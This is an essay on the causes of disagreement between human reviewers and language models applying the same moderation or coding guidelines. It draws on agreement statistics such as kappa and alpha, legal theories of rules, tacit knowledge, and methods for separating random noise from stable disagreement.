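# Why humans and AI models disagree when they apply the same guidelines

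## The four causes and why one agreement score cannot separate them

Organisations that need thousands of consistent judgements about texts usually write guidelines first. A social media company has a content policy, an AI developer has a safety policy or a model specification (a document that sets out how its models should behave), and a team of political scientists has a codebook. Reviewers, whom some papers call annotators or coders, apply the guidelines to each item (a single post, conversation or document) and give it a label such as "remove" or "keep". Large language models now do much of the same work from the same guidelines, and their labels often differ from the reviewers'. These differences matter because developers train and test AI systems on such labels, and because a platform that misidentifies the cause may rewrite a sound rule or replace a sound model.

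Platforms try to prevent disagreement by drafting their rules carefully. According to *CoPE* (2025), a paper on a small language model for content labelling, policy teams generally write frontline rules as black-and-white codes that leave reviewers as little discretion as possible, and make them more exacting as they try to cover each new edge case. Even rules written this way can be applied differently, as the following example shows.

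Suppose the only rule is "Remove posts that praise violence", and a user writes, "'Whoever burned that depot did the town a favour.' My uncle, at dinner. Charming man." A human reviewer keeps the post and the model removes it. This disagreement could have at least four different causes.

The wording may be at fault. The rule could concern the words a post contains, in which case the uncle's praise is enough for removal, or the attitude of the person posting, in which case it is not. Either reading is reasonable, so this is *indeterminate text*, guideline wording that leaves more than one label defensible for an item. (Legal theorists, who speak of the "open texture" of rules, doubt that any drafter can remove it entirely.) Or the reviewer may think that quoted praise counts and have pressed the wrong key. She may have been near the end of a shift and repeated the label she had given the previous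 thirty posts. That is *reviewer error*, a label that the reviewer would withdraw after a careful second look at the same item and guideline text.

Suppose everyone accepts that the rule concerns the poster's own attitude. "Charming man" is sarcasm, so the post should stay up, but the model mistook the remark for a sincere compliment and removed the post. A *competence gap* is a model's failure to understand an item, or to follow the guideline's text when that text settles the case.

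The remaining history requires a team of reviewers. Two years ago its members argued over some court reports and agreed that quotations stay up if the poster names the speaker. New reviewers learn this from colleagues in their first week, but nobody has added it to the written rule, so the model had only the rule's one sentence to go on. This is an *unwritten practice*, a settled way of deciding cases that a team of reviewers shares but the guideline does not state. Part of such a practice may be tacit knowledge, which people can apply without being able to put it into words.

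Two other sources of disagreement can be mistaken for any of these. The first is *unequal inputs*, where the reviewer and the model saw different information about the item. The reviewer may have had the whole thread, including an afternoon of messages in which the poster condemned the fire, while the model received only the post. The second is a *value difference*, where people read the text the same way but still disagree because they weigh the harms differently. One person fears copycats and would take down any repetition of praise for arson, while another thinks it worse to silence somebody who is exposing a relative's views. A model that learned from the labels of one camp would tend to reproduce that camp's answer.

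### What each cause would call for

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement in AI safety labelling, each with a different remedy. Operational failures, where a person misunderstands the task or makes a mistake, call for training and quality control. Ambiguous policy calls for clearer wording. When people hold different values, the organisation has to deliberate about whose view its policy should follow. Majority voting, the usual practice, treats all three the same way.

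Their first category is somewhat wider than reviewer error because it also includes raters who misunderstand the task. In DICES, a public dataset in which 123 people rated each of 350 conversations with a chatbot, some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although they were asked to judge the chatbot's reply. Such a rater may not withdraw the label on a second look unless she first gets better instructions.

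The other causes have different remedies. If the model lacks competence, the remedy is to use a stronger model or send that class of item to people. If the inputs are unequal, the remedy is to give the model the thread, without changing the guideline. If people follow an unwritten practice, the remedy is to write it down, provided the organisation still wants it once it is stated openly.

A drafter who records an unwritten practice only has to write down an answer that already exists, but a drafter who fixes indeterminate text has to choose one. That choice may be about values. For example, Oesterling and colleagues cite a principle that asks for outputs that "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The phrase is vague, and anyone who makes it precise has to decide whose understanding of those words prevails.

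Redrafting guidelines to raise agreement can also make the labels worse. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) retells a story about UCLA researchers who classified television programmes by violence and concentrated on getting their coders to agree. The coders did agree, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

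### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

A company usually has a batch of posts to examine rather than a single disputed one, and it tends to compute an agreement score first. Suppose the reviewer and the model each label the same 100 posts under the rule about violence.

| | Model removes | Model keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer removes** | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **Reviewer keeps** | 4 | 86 | 90 |
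| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of posts with matching labels: 6 + 86 = 92, or 92%. The figure flatters both parties, because two judges who hardly ever remove anything will match on most posts whatever they read. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The reviewer removes 10% of posts and so does the model. If each scattered those removals at random, both would remove a given post with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both would keep it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Kappa is the observed agreement above chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve above chance:

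κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 0.56

Kappa is 1 when two judges agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that. On a widely used scale from 1977, 0.56 is "moderate" agreement, but *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, notes that not all researchers accept the scale's thresholds.

Krippendorff's alpha is instead calculated from disagreement, as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of judges, even when some have skipped items. For two judges with complete labels, alpha and kappa are very nearly equivalent, though James describes them as equivalent. Alpha is 0.558 for the table above and kappa is 0.556, because alpha pools both judges' labels and makes a small correction for sample size.

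Both measures depend heavily on how common each label is. If the invented batch still had eight splits but was balanced, with 46 posts that both judges remove and 46 that both keep, kappa would rise from 0.56 to 0.84, even though the judges would disagree exactly as often. Real data show the same effect. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) uses 100 coded texts from each of 14 political science studies. When the three coders judged whether a text concerned commercial issues, they matched on 90% of pairwise comparisons, but alpha was only 0.372. On a task about finance, they matched on 86%, and alpha was 0.639. In small samples, a single label can also change the score noticeably. If the reviewer in the invented batch decided to remove one of the four posts that only the model had removed, kappa would rise from 0.56 to 0.63.

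Kraus and Kroll advise researchers to use chance-corrected scores instead of percentage agreement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports both, because nearly every answer to a safety evaluation question such as "Did the model refuse?" can be "no", and kappa and alpha may then be low even when the judges mostly agree. Reporting both seems better, since neither can be interpreted without knowing how rare the rarer label is.

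### Eight splits, any cause

Neither number contains a reason. Kappa takes in four counts, and every one of the causes can produce those four counts.

Several different causes could produce the same eight disagreements, and kappa would be 0.56 in each case. The guideline's wording could explain all eight if the four posts that only the reviewer removed cheer a knockout in a boxing match and the four that only the model removed quote other people's praise, because the wording leaves open whether sport counts as violence and whether quoting counts as praise. The reviewer might instead have made eight mistakes, wrongly removing four posts and wrongly leaving four up. The model might have missed the slang in four posts that celebrate a stabbing and the sarcasm in four others. Or the team may have two unwritten habits, removing a number that a local gang uses as a salute and leaving attributed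 quotations up. Unequal inputs, value differences or any mixture of these causes would fit as easily. Xu and Jurgens (2026) write in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, that kappa and alpha "conflate ambiguity with unreliability".

The full table contains one weak clue that the score discards, the direction of each disagreement. If the model alone had removed all eight posts, random slips would be an unlikely explanation, and a stricter reading or a one-sided habit would be more likely. The four-and-four pattern rules out less than it seems to, since two habits can cancel each other out. Direction also doesn't identify the cause. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026) compared the researchers' answers about privacy policies with a model's and sorted the discrepancies into four categories: human error, model error, model more permissive,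 and model more restrictive. The last two categories name only a direction. To explain them, the researchers had to go back to the cases, where they found, for instance, that the model had sometimes been stricter because it interpreted a passage literally.

### The reference label

Most evaluations of models skip this question by naming a *reference label*, the label that counts as correct, which is often an expert's decision or a majority vote. If the reviewer's labels are the reference for the 100 posts, the model has an accuracy of 92%, with four false alarms and four misses. Making the model the reference instead gives the reviewer an accuracy of 92%, with eight errors, although no label has changed. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) points out that agreement and accuracy are the same formula once an annotator serves as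 ground truth, and that kappa becomes chance-corrected accuracy. Accuracy therefore cannot show who erred, or whether anyone did, because the choice of reference determines in advance whose labels count as errors.

Nakamura and colleagues point out that a comparison with human reference labels cannot distinguish a wrong model from a wrong human label, or either of these from a text and rule that allow several defensible readings. They also tried to keep unwritten practice from affecting their comparison. Their three coders, who were the authors themselves, did not discuss hard cases, because discussion could have created shared interpretations that were not in the codebook and that the models would not have. They note that in an earlier study by other researchers, the human coders first labelled 20 texts in common and reconciled their differences. This is normal good practice for coding teams,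 but it gives the coders shared precedents that the model never receives. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that coders without training or calibration probably agree less than a trained team would.

The reference labels can themselves be wrong. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) estimated label errors of 6% to 21% in existing datasets and concluded that many supposed model errors were human mistakes. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues had two models check news summaries for claims that the source article did not support. Where both models disagreed with the dataset's label, adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases (71%) on one dataset and 55 of 63 (87%) on the other. The adjudicators, two of the paper's authors, could see the models' reasons and the passages the models had marked, which may have biased them towards the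 models' answers. They also used their own definitions of an unsupported claim. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust those reference labels, but much weaker reason to think the models were right.

In one of the two datasets, three experts had scored each summary for consistency from 1 to 5, and a later conversion to reference labels marked a summary as faulty if any expert gave it less than a 5. The models' prompt did not mention this threshold, so some of the "errors" may have come from a rule that the models never received.

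Rechecking only the disagreements also introduces a bias. With two possible labels, each rechecked disagreement either remains a model error or becomes a match, so the model's score can rise but not fall. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) points out that the annotator and the model may both be wrong on items where they agree. In the invented batch, any such errors would be among the 92 matching posts, which nobody would think to recheck.

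### How researchers classify the sources

Xu and Jurgens review more than 110 works, nearly all on disagreement among people, and sort the sources of disagreement into three groups. Data factors come from the item and include missing context, ambiguous language and things no reader could know from the text. Task factors come from what the organisers set up, including unclear guidelines, the label scale, the order of items and poor working conditions. Annotator factors come from the person and include stable personal leanings, group background and inconsistency. Xu and Jurgens also classify variation as systematic or random, because a model can learn the systematic part.

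In this scheme, reviewer error is a random annotator factor and value difference is a systematic one. Indeterminate text belongs partly to each of two groups. Xu and Jurgens observe that the same text can be ambiguous under one task and unambiguous under another. The post about the depot, for example, is hard to judge under a rule on praise but easy under a rule on posts that mention fires. Xu and Jurgens also describe an older scheme, by Sandri and colleagues in 2023, whose categories are closer to the terms defined above: sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Sandri and colleagues found that subjectivity was the main source of disagreement in labelling offensive language.

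The schemes classify unclear guidelines differently. Kraus and Kroll count them as noise, which they define as unwanted variation that obscures an item's true label. Xu and Jurgens treat an underspecified task as a source of systematic divergence, since it permits several valid interpretations. The second view fits indeterminate text better, because when the wording makes two labels defensible, there is no true label to obscure. Xu and Jurgens admit that the three groups sometimes cannot be separated cleanly in practice, and that disagreement in a dataset may mix real differences of perspective with confusion and fatigue.

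A classification of human disagreement has no obvious place for a model's competence gap. It also misses unwritten practice, because reviewers who share a practice agree with one another, so the practice doesn't show up in a dataset of their disagreements. Their agreement then looks like proof that the guideline is clear. The practice becomes visible only when a model or someone from outside the team applies the same text without it.

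## What theories of rules say a written text can settle

Legal theorists and philosophers of language have disputed since the 1940s whether a rule's words alone settle how it applies. Their positions lead to different views of when a label is an error. When an outsider and a team apply the same words differently, we can say that the outsider followed the rule and the team followed something else only if the words alone settle the answer.

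### Core and penumbra

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is less clear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart argues that people could not use a general word to make rules unless it had some standard instances that nobody doubts, which he calls its "core of settled meaning". Other items fall in a *penumbra* because they share some features with the standard instances but lack others. Hart notes that someone has to decide whether a toy car, for example, counts as a vehicle. Logic cannot settle this, because it only determines what follows once that decision is made.

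Hart thinks a judge should make such decisions in light of the rule's aims, and he doesn't consider them arbitrary. He describes a judge who instead takes three features of an ordinary car (it normally runs on land, it can carry a person, and it can propel itself) and treats them as the test for "vehicle" everywhere. This judge has to ban an electric toy car and admit bicycles. A model or a reviewer with a private checklist for "praise" could make the same mistake.

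On Hart's account, a label is an error if it contradicts the rule's core of settled meaning. In the penumbra, where the rule's application is uncertain, neither of two competing labels contradicts the rule, though one may rest on much worse reasons than the other. An evaluator who accepted this would first have to decide which items fall in the core, then calculate accuracy only on those.

The American legal theorist Lon Fuller thought Hart had oversimplified even the core. He gave the example of a working military truck that some citizens want to mount in the park as a memorial. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought it far from clear that the rule excluded this one. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, points out that Fuller objected to the idea that language alone fixes the core, and would have had little quarrel with Hart's account of the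 penumbra.

The same problem arises if a museum posts a 1914 recruiting poster that glorifies a bayonet charge, with a curator's note about the men who died. A model that removes the post under the rule "Remove posts that praise violence" follows the rule's wording, while a reviewer who keeps it follows what she takes to be the rule's purpose. Neither can show that the other is wrong until somebody decides whether purpose may override wording.

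### Cases that nobody foresaw

A drafter may be unable to eliminate the penumbra by adding bicycles, skates and memorials to the rule one at a time. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a reason to think so in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, explain that on his account a word has *open texture* if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether it applies. Waismann asks whether a cat that grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, would be a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties. The way people have used "cat" so far doesn't settle the question.

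Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. People already apply vague words such as "pink" and "heap" in a fluctuating way, and a more accurate rule can fix that. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of agreeing to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. No rule can remove open texture, because the drafter doesn't know where doubt will come from. Shapiro and Roberts take the example of "mother" from a dictionary of philosophy. The word caused little trouble until medicine allowed one woman to supply the egg and another to carry the child. They observe that such doubts can arise when something speakers took for granted stops being true.

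Moderation rules also have presuppositions. The rule "Remove intimate images shared without the consent of the person shown" presupposes that the image shows a person. A synthetic image that blends two real faces violates that presupposition, however carefully the drafter defined "intimate" and "consent".

Shapiro and Roberts say a community can decide the new cases, let the word take on two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother", though some open texture may remain. If Waismann is right, a label given before such a decision was not an error, even if the decision went the other way. A platform that relabels last year's images under this year's wording and counts every change as a past mistake is therefore faulting its reviewers for not predicting the new wording.

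Some philosophers would exempt words like "gold" because they think such words refer to natural categories whose boundaries science can discover. Shapiro and Roberts take no side. The exemption may suit some medical grading, where a later biopsy can prove a label wrong whatever the guideline's writers meant, but it hardly suits words like "praise" or "harassment".

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* makes a different criticism, that Waismann does not satisfactorily separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. A word may have no settled application to a case, or it may have one that nobody can establish. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin based his reply to Hart's followers on a similar distinction.

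### Dworkin's reply

Dworkin (1978), in *No Right Answer?*, imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom sues to enforce it. The public is divided about whether a Sunday contract is sacrilegious, and few legislators had thought about it. Dworkin argues that the question may still have a right answer.

He first separates the vagueness of a word from its legal effect. Lawyers have canons of interpretation, principles for deciding what force an unclear text should have. A lawyer may ask what most of the legislators had in mind, or which reading best serves the principles that justify the statute. She may also hold that vague wording changes the law only as far as its indisputable core. Under this last canon, "sacrilegious" stays vague, but Tom still wins unless Sunday contracts fall within that core.

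A moderation team can do the same by adding "If a post does not clearly praise violence, keep it." It will still be unclear whether some posts clearly praise violence. Dworkin's answer is that if every statement is true, false or neither, then a statement that is neither is not true, and the default applies. But he concedes in a footnote that a person applying such an instruction may still be unsure which side a case falls on. Reviewers can therefore still disagree, but about whether a post clearly praises violence instead of whether it praises violence at all.

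Dworkin then argues that a question can have a right answer even when competent people disagree about it. He describes a game in which readers debate questions Dickens left open in David Copperfield, such as whether David had an affair with his friend Steerforth. They judge each answer by how well it explains what David does in the book. Nobody can prove an answer, but some arguments are better than others. Sometimes the case for one answer is so strong that the group would call a dissenter incompetent, and sometimes competent players can reasonably disagree. Dworkin thinks legal argument works in much the same way, and that a proposition of law is true if the best justification of the settled law supports it more strongly than its opposite.

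If that holds for guidelines, one of two conflicting labels may be wrong even though both judges were careful and nobody can demonstrate the mistake. The wrong label would not be reviewer error as defined earlier, because the reviewer would stand by it on a second look. An evaluator who scores it as an error is taking a side in the dispute.

Guidelines probably leave more questions without an answer than the legal systems Dworkin had in mind. He thought true ties must be extremely rare in the United States and Britain, where settled law is so dense that one side nearly always has the better case, but that they could arise more easily in immature systems with few settled rules. Even in his literary game, nothing in the novel bears on whether David had type A blood, and a shorter novel would leave more such questions. By the same reasoning, a two-page content policy should leave many questions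 unanswered. Reviewers on a platform with thousands of reasoned past decisions have far more to argue from, but a model that receives only the two pages has none of those decisions.

### Four ways a text can fail

So far, "indeterminacy" has referred to several kinds of failure. *Vagueness* is the lack of a sharp boundary along a scale. "Remove graphic injuries" covers an open fracture but not a grazed knee, and a deep cut with stitches is a borderline case. *Ambiguity* means having two or more distinct readings. "Remove home addresses and phone numbers" may or may not cover a dentist's work number, depending on whether "home" also modifies "phone numbers".

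*Conflict* arises when two rules each give a clear answer and the answers differ. Under one rule, moderators must remove photographs of corpses, under another they must keep evidence of war crimes, and a user posts a picture of bodies in a street after shelling. *Silence* means that no rule covers the case. For example, a policy that covers only threats, nudity and spam has no rule about a recording that uses a cloned voice to make it sound as if a neighbour is insulting his wife.

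Drafters can narrow vagueness with a threshold, remove ambiguity by rewriting the sentence, and resolve conflict with an order of priority. Silence may need no repair. Dworkin denies that "there is no answer" follows from "the law provides nothing either way", since the law is not a person who might have declined to speak. On a platform that allows everything it does not forbid, the cloned voice stays up. A research codebook that requires one of five topics for every text may have no such default, in which case a text on a sixth topic has no correct label. Because of open texture, a drafter who has repaired every failure she knows of should still expect more.

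### Practice as part of the rule

All these accounts allow that wording, perhaps with the help of purpose or principle, can settle some cases. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) raises a more radical worry, the paradox that a rule could not determine any course of action because every course of action can be made to accord with it. For example, if a reviewer has removed 500 posts for praising violence, none of them about a fictional character, her record fits both "remove praise of violence" and "remove praise of violence against real people". If she explains which she meant, her explanation can also be read in more than one way.

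Wittgenstein thought the paradox came from wrongly assuming that grasping a rule always means interpreting it. He called following a rule a practice and did not conclude that rules are empty. Saul Kripke's 1982 book developed these ideas into an influential account of meaning. On this account, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, members of a speech community may say that a speaker means something specific by a word when they observe that her use agrees with theirs in enough cases. Kripke presented the argument as it had struck him and did not endorse it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* make clear. Philosophers still dispute both the argument and its faithfulness to Wittgenstein.

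This reading makes it hard to count indeterminate text and unwritten practice separately. In the earlier example of the burned depot, the team had agreed to keep quotations when the poster names the speaker, and the model removed one. If only the sentence "Remove posts that praise violence" counts as the rule, its wording is indeterminate and the team has filled the gap with a habit. If shared practice helps determine what the rule requires, then "praise" already excludes attributed quotation within that team, so the text is determinate for the people who use it and the model has misapplied it. One could therefore classify the same disagreement as indeterminate text, unwritten practice or even a competence gap.

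Much depends on which community's reading of a rule counts. If it is the team's, the team can hardly be wrong about its own rule, which seems too generous to a team that has slowly drifted from what its organisation wanted. If it is that of all competent readers of English, the team's agreement about quotations is an addition to the rule. An evaluator can use the wider community as a baseline and call a text indeterminate when competent outsiders could defend either label. The evaluator can then count indeterminate cases, but indeterminate wording and the team's own practice still overlap as causes of disagreement wherever the team has settled a question that outsiders would find open. The two causes can be separated only where no practice has formed, or where the team's habit contradicts wording that outsiders find clear.

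### What a team could write down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins sorted this tacit knowledge by why it goes unstated.

*Relational* tacit knowledge stays unspoken because of how people deal with one another, such as when they keep secrets or assume that everybody already knows. The depot team's agreement about quotations is of this kind, and one of its members could easily write it down. Observers of working moderation teams have recorded similar habits.

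*Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body and brain. Polanyi worked out a formula for how a cyclist steers to keep her balance, but nobody learns to ride from it. A reviewer who sees at a glance that a wound is stage make-up has this kind of skill. Scientists could in principle describe what she responds to, but her colleagues could not use the description, so a written guideline is the wrong way to teach the skill. Example images would work better for new reviewers, and perhaps for models.

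*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals acquire it by taking part. Riding a bicycle in traffic requires it, because the rider has to know how drivers in that city treat one another. In moderation it includes sensing that an affectionate nickname has lately become a taunt. A team can write down that the nickname is now an insult, but the entry will go out of date, and no list of entries contains the ability to notice the next change. Collins thought nobody could foresee a way of making this kind of knowledge explicit. His claim is about explicit rules, so a language model could still have the knowledge. It learns usage from an enormous amount of a society's writing without anyone stating the rules, although what it learns this way stops at the date its training data ends.

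Better drafting can therefore remove disagreements that come from relational knowledge. It can do little about somatic knowledge, and it can record the results of collective knowledge only one at a time.

### What would have to change

One disagreement can fit several descriptions, so it helps to define each cause by the change that would end the disagreement if everything else stayed the same.

| Cause | What changes | What then happens |
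|---|---|---|
| Indeterminate text | The wording, in either direction | Both judges give whichever label the new wording requires |
| Reviewer error | The care the reviewer takes | She withdraws her label and gives the model's |
| Competence gap | The model's ability to understand the item or follow the text | The model gives the label that the text already required |
| Unwritten practice | Whether the practice reaches both judges | The model learns it and gives the team's label, or a competent outsider replaces the reviewer and sides with the model |
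| Unequal inputs | What each judge sees | The judges see the same thread and agree |
| Value difference | The weight one judge gives to the competing harms | The judges, who already read the text alike, agree |

The words "in either direction" matter because a rewritten rule can end disagreements that a gap in the text did not cause. If the drafter adds "Keep quotations whose speaker the poster names", the new sentence may fill a real gap, give the model a practice the reviewers already followed, or remind a tired reviewer of what she knew. The opposite sentence, "Remove quotations even when the poster names the speaker", helps to tell these apart. If the text had left the question open, reviewers would accept either sentence as a clarification, but if they had an unwritten practice of keeping such quotations, they would protest that the opposite sentence changed the rule.

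Some disagreements have more than one cause. Suppose the depot reviewer knew the team's agreement about quotations and had seen a thread in which the poster condemned the fire, while the model had neither. Giving the model either one might resolve the disagreement, so both count as causes, and a tally by cause would exceed the number of disagreements. Other disagreements can be resolved only by making more than one change. A model may lack the thread and also be unable to recognise the sarcasm in it. Adding the thread would not help that model, and a model that could recognise the sarcasm would still need the thread. An investigator who tried only one change at a time would find no cause.

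## Repeated labels and the share of disagreement that is noise

Evaluators can estimate how much of the disagreement between judges is random by asking each judge to label the same item twice under the same guideline. A reviewer who mislabelled a post because she was tired may well label it differently the second time, but a reviewer who reads "praise" more broadly than her colleague will probably give the same label again.

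### Level, pattern and occasion noise

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, defines noise as unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be the same. Suppose two reviewers label the same 100 posts under the rule "Remove posts that praise violence". If one removes 30 posts and the other removes 10, they differ in overall strictness, which is *level noise*. If both remove 20, but one is stricter with boxing fans and the other with people who quote threats, they differ in how they react to particular cases, which is *pattern noise*. *Occasion noise* is variation in the labels one reviewer would give the same post at different times, such as on Monday and on Thursday.

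A reviewer's strictness and her reactions to particular cases can both be stable, and they may come from a defensible reading of the rule or from her values. Only occasion noise is random, and even that isn't the same as reviewer error. If the text leaves a question open, a reviewer may label the same case differently on two occasions without making a mistake. Consistent labels can also be wrong, because a reviewer who has misunderstood her instructions may make the same mistake both times.

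An evaluator needs two judgements of the same case to measure occasion noise. A 2011 study found that the share of favourable parole rulings fell steadily over a session and rebounded after the judges' meal breaks, which looks like an effect of hunger or fatigue. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a law article, cites a reply that attributed much of the pattern to the non-random order of the cases. Different cases came up at different times, so the rulings could have varied even if every judge had been consistent.

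### Generalizability theory

Researchers in educational testing separate such sources with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. Classical test theory divides the variation in scores into a true part and a single error term. Generalizability theory divides the error further, for instance among raters, test items and occasions. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to human and model markers of a Chinese language exam.

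For a team of reviewers, the simplest version treats each score as a sum:

score = average + item + reviewer + (reviewer × item) + remainder

If the parts are independent, their variances add up to the total variance. The variance of the reviewer term is level noise, and the variance of the reviewer × item term is stable pattern noise. When reviewers label every item more than once, the remaining variance measures occasion noise. An evaluator with several rules can add a rule term, since some rules are harder to satisfy than others. It can also add a reviewer × rule term, which would be large if reviewers consistently read the same rule differently.

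A first study (a *G-study*) estimates these variances, and a second (a *D-study*) uses them to predict how reliable another design would be. Suppose real differences between posts account for 50 units of variance, level noise for 2, pattern noise for 18 and occasion noise for 30. With one label from one reviewer, half of the variance reflects the posts. Averaging three labels from the same reviewer cuts occasion noise to 10 and raises that share to 50/80, or 63%. Averaging one label from each of three reviewers raises it to 75%, because this also reduces level and pattern noise.

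The same reasoning applies when language models score AI systems on a benchmark. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that if one judge model tends to favour a particular system, only adding more judges will remove that tendency, not adding more test items.

### Correcting for self-contradiction

With two possible labels, a short formula can estimate how often two reviewers really differ. Suppose that each reviewer has a stable judgement of every item, the label she would give most often, and that on any occasion she flips it with a fixed probability *p*. When she labels an item twice, she contradicts herself if exactly one of the two labels is a flip. The probability of that is

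q = 2p(1 − p)

Now let two reviewers label the same items once each. Their stable judgements differ on a share *d* of the items, which nobody can observe directly, and their actual labels differ on a share *D*. Where their stable judgements match, the labels differ only if exactly one reviewer flips, which happens with probability *q*. Where their stable judgements differ, the labels differ unless exactly one reviewer flips. Therefore

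D = (1 − d)q + d(1 − q) = d + q(1 − 2d)

and, solving for *d*,

d = (D − q) / (1 − 2q)

If reviewers contradict themselves on 10% of items and disagree with each other on 22%, then d = 0.12 / 0.80 = 0.15, so their stable judgements differ on 15% of items. In 100 items, the 85 with matching stable judgements produce 8.5 disagreements, all from flips. The other 15 produce 13.5, because flips hide 1.5. So noise accounts for 8.5 of the 22 observed disagreements, or 39%. Subtracting 10 from 22 would give 12%, which understates the stable disagreement because it ignores the differences that flips hide.

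The formula requires independent flips and an accurate *q*. If reviewers remember their first label, they will contradict themselves less often and *q* will be too low. If they change their minds for a good reason, *q* will be too high.

### Flips on borderline items

A fixed flip probability is unrealistic, since hardly anyone wavers over a post that cheers a murder. Suppose that reviewers contradict themselves on 40% of 20 borderline posts and on only 2.5% of the other 80. Their average is still 10%, and they still disagree with each other on 22 posts out of 100, so the formula still puts *d* at 15%. But the true value is about 13% if their stable judgements never differ on the borderline posts, and about 21% if they differ on half of them.

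Uneven flipping across items doesn't bias the formula if it is unrelated to where the stable differences lie. In general, the numerator should be D − q + 2c, where *c* is the covariance across items between the chance of self-contradiction and the presence of a stable difference. Posts that make one person waver probably also divide people with firm views, which would make *c* positive and cause the simple formula to understate the stable differences.

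Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) dealt with this in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* by grouping items according to how evenly annotators split on them and estimating a flip rate for each group. Their largest dataset, from Google's Jigsaw unit, contains 1.8 million online comments that annotators marked as toxic or not, with 100,696 repeat labels. The average flip rate was 12.2%. In one of the most disputed groups, annotators contradicted themselves on 29.1% of repeats, which implies a flip rate of 17.6%.

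Gordon and colleagues then used the flip rates to estimate how annotators would have split if each had given a stable judgement, which they call the "primary label". For two labels, their formula has the same shape as the one above, with the share of annotators choosing a label in place of *D* and *p* in place of *q*. Applied to a comment that 60% of annotators in that group called toxic, it gives about 65%. (The paper's own worked example gives 54%, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

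A hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority label was tested to see how well any classifier could do. Its ROC AUC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, is 1 when the majority label counts as correct, but only 0.73 against the estimated primary labels. Without any noise correction it scores 0.70, so occasion noise explains only a small part of the gap and stable disagreement explains most of it. A stronger model could not close that part of the gap, because no single answer matches everyone's judgment.

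The correction is imperfect. Gordon and colleagues checked it on 577 comments that some people had labelled at least three times, taking each person's most frequent label as the primary one. The correction brought accuracy only 27% closer to the figure they calculated from those labels. They also point out that people who waver on an item may accept either answer, although their method gives a classifier credit for only one.

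Their question also differed from an evaluator's, because they wanted to know how many people would agree with a classifier's decision. Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021), a summary of the work, warns that more precise definitions may lead annotators to suppress their real views to give the "right" answer. That is a drawback in a survey of opinion, but a platform that asks reviewers to apply its policy wants them to set their own views aside.

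### People who label the same items twice

Few researchers collect repeat labels. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. They then had 16 crowdworkers label 50 texts for each of four tasks and label them again two weeks later. The workers agreed with their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time and with one another 66.7% of the time.

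Two of the tasks had only two labels, so the formula applies. When workers judged whether a text was offensive, they contradicted themselves on 25.6% of items and disagreed with each other on 31.7%, which gives a *d* of 12.5%. When they decided whether a phrase referred to something else in the text, the rates were 19.5% and 23.8%, which gives a *d* of 7%. On these figures, noise would account for about 70% of the disagreements about offensiveness.

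That is probably an overestimate for a trained moderation team. The researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and they acknowledge that some of the inconsistency may be inattention. Contradiction rates also varied widely from item to item, which can make the formula inaccurate. Still, the workers agreed with themselves at similar rates, from 67.5% to 81.5%, so a few careless people don't explain the result. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), an earlier study of hate speech labels, found a very similar average of 74.5%.

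Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues hoped that repeat labels would also reveal why people disagree. They proposed that an item is ambiguous or difficult if people contradict themselves as well as each other, and subjective if people are consistent but disagree with each other. To test this, two researchers classified each item as ambiguous, subjective or straightforward. They agreed poorly with each other (kappa ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across tasks), and their classifications did not predict the annotators' agreement scores. The proposal may still be right, but the experiment did not support it.

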